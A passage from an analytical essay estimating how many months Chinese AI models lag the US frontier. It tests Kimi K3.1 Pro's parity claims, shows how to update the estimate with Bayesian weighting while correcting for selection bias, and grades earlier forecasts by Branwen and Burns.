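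Over a longer period, withheld releases could lengthen the internal lag, because Chinese laboratories can't distil models they can't access. The next American release would help to show whether work had continued in private. In the example, if it had, the new model would score about 10.5 points above the last one, which is nine months of progress at the old pace. A much smaller jump would suggest that the frontier had slowed and that Chinese developers had gained ground.

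## How to test a new result and when to revise the estimate

Between September and November 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Tencent and Alibaba all released or previewed new models, and several came with claims to have caught up with American ones. Anyone can check such a claim with published scores and release dates:

1. Write down the claimed capability in words that a test could contradict.
2. Decide what will count as a match before looking at the scores.
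3. Find the first Western system that met that standard.
4. Use the same kind of date for both systems.
5. Prefer scores from people who built neither system.
6. Work out the bracket, and add an allowance for error.
7. Repeat the calculation on a second measure, ideally one that shares no tests with the first.
8. Write down what the new model did not match.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, step by step

DeepSeek V4.1 Pro would be a newer test case, but in early November it was apparently still in limited testing. *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro service had improved without any announcement. The developer of LobeHub, a program for running AI agents, tested the service on his private set of 50 tasks. It solved 32, up from 24 for the August version. The site inferred that DeepSeek was testing V4.1 Pro on its customers. That may be right, but the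 eight-task gain could partly be luck, and outsiders couldn't be sure which model he had tested.

Alibaba previewed Qwen4-Max without publishing any benchmark scores, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 23 October, is a better case for testing the estimate because Artificial Analysis has evaluated it.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls K3.1 Pro the company's most capable open-weight model of its size, with major advances in coding, 3D modelling and financial research. That compares it only with Moonshot's earlier models. The Austrian site news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports a stronger claim from Moonshot's own tests, that the model is just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in programming. We can therefore test whether K3.1 Pro performs at the level of the American flagships of September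 2026, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which an outside company runs. We will count K3.1 Pro as matching any model whose score it equals on that index.

K3.1 Pro scored 55 on that index, according to *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* on the Belarusian site kv.by. Only Claude Opus 5.5 (58), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (56) and Meta's Muse Wonder Full (56) scored higher. Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, appears to have come out first. Franzen (2026) adds in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out on 3 September.

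All of these are product releases. Moonshot promised the weights for 4 November and has since published them, but the American companies never released theirs, so there is no American date to compare with the weights release. The lag from the two American product releases to 23 October is 31 to 50 days, or 1.0 to 1.6 months.

The uncertainty is much larger than that bracket. In July, Kimi K3 was 1.5 months behind on the same index but 4.9 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The difference of 3.4 months is a reasonable allowance for error in any one lag from the Artificial Analysis index. With that allowance, K3.1 Pro could be anywhere from level with the frontier to nearly five months behind it.

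The way K3.1 Pro improved is another reason for caution. It has the same architecture and size as Kimi K3 but received more training. According to kv.by, its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, rose from 13 to 65.7 per cent. But its score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose only from 56 to 61 per cent, according to news.at.

Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* shows that Terminal-Bench 4.0 is one of the ten tests in the index. If the ten tests counted equally and Artificial Analysis measured a similar rise on Terminal-Bench 4.0, that test would account for about five of the 11 points that K3.1 Pro gained over K3. The gain may be real, but much of it seems to come from one kind of task.

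The seventh step is harder, because Epoch AI's September table is too old to include K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's own results are the main alternative:

| Measure | Who ran it | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Artificial Analysis | 55 | 58 | below 55 | 1.0 to 1.6 months |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Moonshot | 65.7% | 66.4% | 58.2% | 1.0 to 1.6 months |
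| BenchCAD (computer-aided design), with tools | Moonshot | 92.7% | 96.2% | 95.9% | more than 1.6 months |
| Stress test for invented answers (lower is better) | Moonshot | 8.3% | not given | 5.5% | more than 1.6 months |

Terminal-Bench adds little evidence because it is already in the index. The last two rows give only a lower limit on the gap, because Moonshot's comparison doesn't show when an older American model first reached K3.1 Pro's score.

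K3.1 Pro matched GPT-6 Astra overall on one outside index and in command-line work on Moonshot's own test. It did not match Astra on computer-aided design with tools or on avoiding invented answers. Outside evaluators have not yet tested it on research mathematics or cybersecurity, where Kimi K3 was weakest. Until they do, K3.1 Pro counts as a partial replication.

A model's score also depends on which version is tested. Moonshot left cybersecurity material out of the training for the version it released for download. According to kv.by, this cut the score on the company's hardest test of software vulnerabilities from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent. The index score of 55 is for the version Moonshot offered online in October, and the downloadable one may score slightly differently.

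### How far one result should move the estimate

Suppose that before a new release we put the Chinese lag at seven months, Epoch AI's long-run average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 months. That means roughly a two-in-three chance that the lag is between 4.5 and 9.5 months. A new Chinese model then appears, and we measure its lag at three months, with an error of three months. If s is the standard deviation of the old estimate and e is the error of the new measurement, the usual rule for combining them is:

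weight = s² / (s² + e²)

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (measured lag − old estimate)

The weight on the new result is 6.25 / 15.25, or 0.41. The measured lag is four months shorter than the old estimate, so the estimate falls by 0.41 × 4, or about 1.6 months, to about 5.4 months. Its standard deviation falls from 2.5 to 1.9 months.

If a second, independent result also gives three months, its weight is only 0.29, because the estimate is now more certain. The new estimate is about 4.7 months, still well above three.

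The size of the error strongly affects the estimate. The first result would have cut the estimate to 3.6 months if the error had been one month instead of three, but only to 6.4 months if it had been six.

The formula requires the results to be independent, which is a hard condition to meet. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro share a developer and an architecture, and both had short lags on the Artificial Analysis index. If that index overrates Moonshot's models, both results are affected, and the second adds much less evidence than the formula implies. A short lag for a DeepSeek model on Epoch AI's index would be far more informative.

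K3.1 Pro's lag also needs adjusting before it goes into the formula. The middle of its bracket is 1.3 months, but that is the lag on release day, while Epoch AI's seven months is an average over all days. Since early 2025, Chinese developers have set a new national record on the ECI roughly every two months, so on an average day the best Chinese model is about a month old. Adding that month gives 2.3 months. With an error of 3.4 months, the estimate falls from 7 to about 5.4, the same as in the example above.

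That would be the right answer if we had picked K3.1 Pro at random from the recent Chinese releases, but we picked it partly because it had done so well.

### Results that make the news

If ten Chinese releases were each exactly seven months behind the frontier, and evaluators measured each lag with an error of three months, the shortest measured lag would be about 2.4 months on average. Journalists might write only about that release because it seemed closest to the frontier. A reader who put 2.4 months into the formula without knowing about the other nine results would cut the estimate to about 5.1 months, even though the true lag was still seven.

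Real coverage is less selective than this, but the coverage of Kimi K3 shows the effect. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that within hours of its launch the model topped the coding leaderboard of Arena, a site where people compare models' work and vote. It was the first Chinese model to do so. In the same article, a technology executive said that the open-source gap was collapsing exponentially, that it had shrunk from ten months to four, and that it would soon be gone.

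K3 made headlines for its best result, but the blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary ECI score, a measure of overall performance, was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. He put the model at least four months behind the frontier, and probably six.

A week after the launch, Semafor's *View* described a familiar pattern in which Chinese open-weight models look great on paper, attract attention and then disappoint in use. The column blamed benchmarks, which it compared to take-home tests that are easy to cheat on. It didn't count how many releases had followed the pattern. Some of this disappointment would occur even if every developer were honest, because a model that makes news for an unusually high score will usually do less well on the next test.

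Press attention can also reflect marketing. K3.1 Pro's launch coincided with allegations about paid influencers, according to the headline of Franzen's report. If companies pay for publicity, the most discussed releases are even less representative.

Results that look bad for China are also reported selectively. Tom's Hardware reported an 18-point gap in November, but much of the apparent collapse in Chinese models' performance came from new tests in the index.

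To avoid selection bias, we can choose the cases in advance. For example, we could decide now to measure the next flagship from each of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai on the same index, however much attention it gets. A model released without scores, such as the Qwen4-Max preview, would stay on the list as a missing result, because developers have less reason to publish poor scores. When someone else has already chosen the case, the simplest correction is to assume a larger error. Doubling K3.1 Pro's error to 6.8 months would cut its weight from 0.35 to 0.12, and the estimate would fall only to about 6.4 months.

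### Evidence for a shorter or longer lag

We can set the kind of threshold the LessWrong author wanted using the ten completed lags in Epoch AI's data, which average 6.0 months with a standard deviation of 1.3 months.

The estimate can be tested by measuring how long Chinese developers take to match each of the next six American records on the ECI after a fixed date. If the six lags average less than 4.7 months, the lag has probably shortened. If they average more than 7.3 months, it has probably grown. An average between these limits is consistent with no change. The limits allow for about two standard errors on either side.

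The result has to include all six lags, even any that are unfinished. One Chinese release can end several lags at once, so a result such as 4.6 months should not be treated as conclusive.

Recent claims of a shorter lag mostly fall well short of this standard. In October, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017, an update of V4.1 Flash. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* reported that it scored 77.0 on DeepSWE, a software development test, against 74.0 for Claude Opus 5. But DeepSeek ran the comparison itself, and Anthropic had already followed Opus 5, released in July, with Opus 5.5. At face value, the result suggests a lag of less than three months on one test, not a lead. IBTimes Australia's *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* reported that analysts had already criticised DeepSeek for comparing V4 Pro with older rivals.

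On the Artificial Analysis index, V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 45, ten points below K3.1 Pro. When DeepSeek launched the original V4.1 Flash in September, Franzen wrote in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026) that early outside evidence pointed to good performance for the price, not a clear lead in ability. A cheaper model at the same level of ability doesn't shorten the lag in months.

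An American record that stayed unmatched for an unusually long time would be evidence of a longer lag. The best candidate was GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March 2026, because Kimi K3 fell just short of it in July. K3.1 Pro needed to be only slightly better than K3 to match it, and probably was. If Epoch AI's score confirms this, the lag was 7.6 months, which is within the range of earlier lags.

### Evidence that the lag differs by field

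To show that the lag depends on the field, we need results for the same model in different fields at about the same time, and these exist for Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 led in coding the visible parts of websites. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 scored 1,679 on Arena's frontend coding board, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. If Arena uses the standard Elo scale from chess, people preferred K3's work to Fable 5's about 57 per cent of the time. But K3 scored only about 39 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90 per cent.

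Cybersecurity tests also show a gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in the Chrome tests by UK AISI and CAISI, while the leading American models scored 76.2 per cent. K3 completed the institutes' simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest American model.

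K3 therefore led in one field but was more than seven months behind in research mathematics. No plausible error in one test could produce a difference that large, so this is the best-supported revision. The national average can still be right, but a company that wants a model for designing web pages should ignore it.

Test conditions can matter as much as the field being tested. OhmyNews compares V4.1 Flash and Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Without tools, Opus 5 scored 56.3 and V4.1 Flash scored 36.8. When both models could search the web and run code, they were nearly level, at 63.6 for Opus 5 and 63.9 for V4.1 Flash.

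The article concludes that the Chinese gap almost disappears once a model can use tools. But many of the exam's questions are public, so the gap may shrink because models with web access find discussions of the answers. Repeating the comparison with unpublished questions would help separate the two explanations.

### Three Chinese results at the frontier

The old pattern would fail completely if Chinese developers started to reach new capabilities first and Western ones followed. Kimi K3's first place on one Arena board is an example, but no Chinese model has ever topped Epoch AI's index. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* claims that Chinese models led on some benchmarks but doesn't list them, because a commenter declined the author's offer to find them.

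Branwen had been asking for such a list for years. Every six months or so, he posted some recent Western advances on Twitter and asked readers for three Chinese results, recent or older, that were plausibly as good. By mid-2024, he said, he had received about one valid answer.

There are stronger candidates now, mostly methods. The first is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024. As a language model writes, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, and in a long text these fill much of the chip's memory. DeepSeek's method instead stores one small compressed vector per token in each layer and computes the keys and values from it. The company reported that this and related choices cut the stored data by 93 per cent compared with its earlier 67-billion-parameter model. Google researchers had already saved memory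 in 2019 and 2023 by letting parts of the network share keys and values, but the learned compression appears to have been new.

DeepSeek published another method, **group relative policy optimisation** (GRPO), in February 2024. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, and the standard method trains a second network to predict how large the reward will be. GRPO does without that network. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score relative to the group:

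advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Researchers in Amsterdam had already used other samples as a baseline in 2019. DeepSeek adapted the idea to language models, and many researchers outside China have used the result.

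**The R1 training recipe** is the most famous candidate. OpenAI released the first models with this capability, o1, in September 2024, but kept the method secret. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a detailed account of how to train a comparable model. It also trained a version called R1-Zero with no human-written examples of reasoning, using only rewards that a program could check. R1-Zero's score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. The Allen Institute for AI, in Seattle, had published smaller-scale work with checkable rewards two months earlier. DeepSeek was therefore the first to show publicly that the approach worked at this level.

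Moonshot's use of the Muon optimiser is a weaker candidate because the original idea came from the American researcher Keller Jordan and his collaborators, who introduced Muon in 2024. An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data. In 2025 Moonshot modified Muon to train Kimi K2 and showed that it worked on a model with a trillion parameters.

| Candidate | Date | Earlier Western work | Was the Chinese result first? |
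|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | other ways to save the same memory | apparently, as a published method |
| GRPO | February 2024 | similar baselines | in this form |
| R1 training recipe | January 2025 | o1, with its method secret | in publication, but not in capability |
| Muon for a trillion-parameter model | 2025 | the optimiser itself | in scale only, as far as is public |
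| Kimi K3 in frontend coding | July 2026 | lower scores on the same board | yes, on that board |

This list meets a reasonable reading of Branwen's challenge. Latent attention, the R1 recipe and K3's frontend coding were each plausibly at or past the public frontier in their area. Someone who wants an advance as important as o1 could still reject all three.

The challenge is fair in some ways. It requires only three results and only parity, and people can answer with hindsight, when it is clearer which ideas mattered. But Branwen set no standard in advance and judged the answers himself, so respondents couldn't know what would count. He also relied on whoever replied on Twitter, and many of them may have known little about Chinese research.

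Secrecy further complicates the challenge, because OpenAI or Google may have privately used something like latent attention before May 2024. That possibility weakens every Chinese claim to be first, but it shouldn't count as a Western first either. A fairer version would require both sides to show a dated publication, no earlier public equivalent, and evidence that other groups adopted the method.

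Three first-rate Chinese results in two years would not show that China leads, because a follower with several thousand good researchers can produce that many while the leader produces many more. But such results contradict the stronger claim that Chinese laboratories only copy.

### Predictions made in advance

Forecasts avoid some of these problems because they are chosen before anyone knows whether they will come true. In *The State of Chinese AI*, published in November 2024, Branwen asked readers to check three things after six, twelve and eighteen months. He posed them as questions, but his expected answers are clear from the essay.

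For May 2025, he asked whether readers would be reading research papers in Mandarin or English, and where the latest result everyone was rushing to imitate had come from. The first question was a poor test, since DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories write their most important papers in English. The answer to the second counted against his view, because the result researchers were most visibly trying to reproduce that spring was DeepSeek's R1. He could reply that R1 was a response to o1.

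For November 2025, he asked whether the world's best AI data centre was in mainland China. "Best" is vague, but the answer was clear enough, since the largest known ones were in the United States. The underlying problem remained in December 2026, when *陸算力助攻AI獲利爆發 德銀估推理API毛利率高達80%*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, cited a Deutsche Bank report that large-scale pre-training still depended on leading foreign computing power.

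For May 2026, Branwen asked whether readers were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was "substantially, undeniably better" than any Western one. They had no good reason to, since the best Chinese model was then about ten points behind on Epoch AI's index. But the wording set a very high bar for the other side, because Branwen's answer would still have been right if Chinese models had exactly matched Western ones.

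Andrew Burns, who argued with Branwen about Vidu, made riskier forecasts with probabilities in mid-2024. He gave a 60 per cent chance that a Chinese model would top the LMSYS leaderboard, now called Arena, by the end of that year. Google and OpenAI held the top places instead. One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. His forecast scores 0.36, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying fifty-fifty. Kimi K3 reached first place in July 2026, more than eighteen months after his deadline, and the reports at the time mention only coding.

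| Who | Prediction | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen | important papers will be in English | May 2025 | right, but a poor test |
| Branwen | the most imitated result will be Western | May 2025 | probably wrong |
| Branwen | the best AI data centre will be outside mainland China | November 2025 | right |
| Branwen | no Chinese model will be undeniably better for the hardest tasks | May 2026 | right |
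| Burns, 60% | a Chinese model will top the LMSYS leaderboard | end of 2024 | wrong |
| Burns, 80% | video generation "beyond Sora" will be widely available in China | end of 2024 | wide release right, "beyond Sora" too vague |
| Burns, 50% | a Chinese firm will make chips of similar quality to TSMC's or Samsung's | mid-2026 | probably wrong |
| Burns, 70% | cheap Chinese robots will overwhelm Western markets | no date | too vague to grade |

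Burns was right that Chinese users would soon have a video generator, since Kling opened to everyone in July 2024. Whether it was "beyond Sora" depends on which version of Sora he meant and who was judging. He also predicted that the Chinese system would need less than half of Sora's computing power, but nobody can check this because OpenAI hasn't published how much Sora needs.

His chip forecast is similarly hard to judge, because "similar quality" could refer to the manufacturing process or the finished chip. He was probably wrong about finished chips. In figures that DeepSeek published in December 2026, reported by 聯合新聞網, Huawei's Ascend 950DT generated text at about 42 per cent of the speed of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which TSMC makes.
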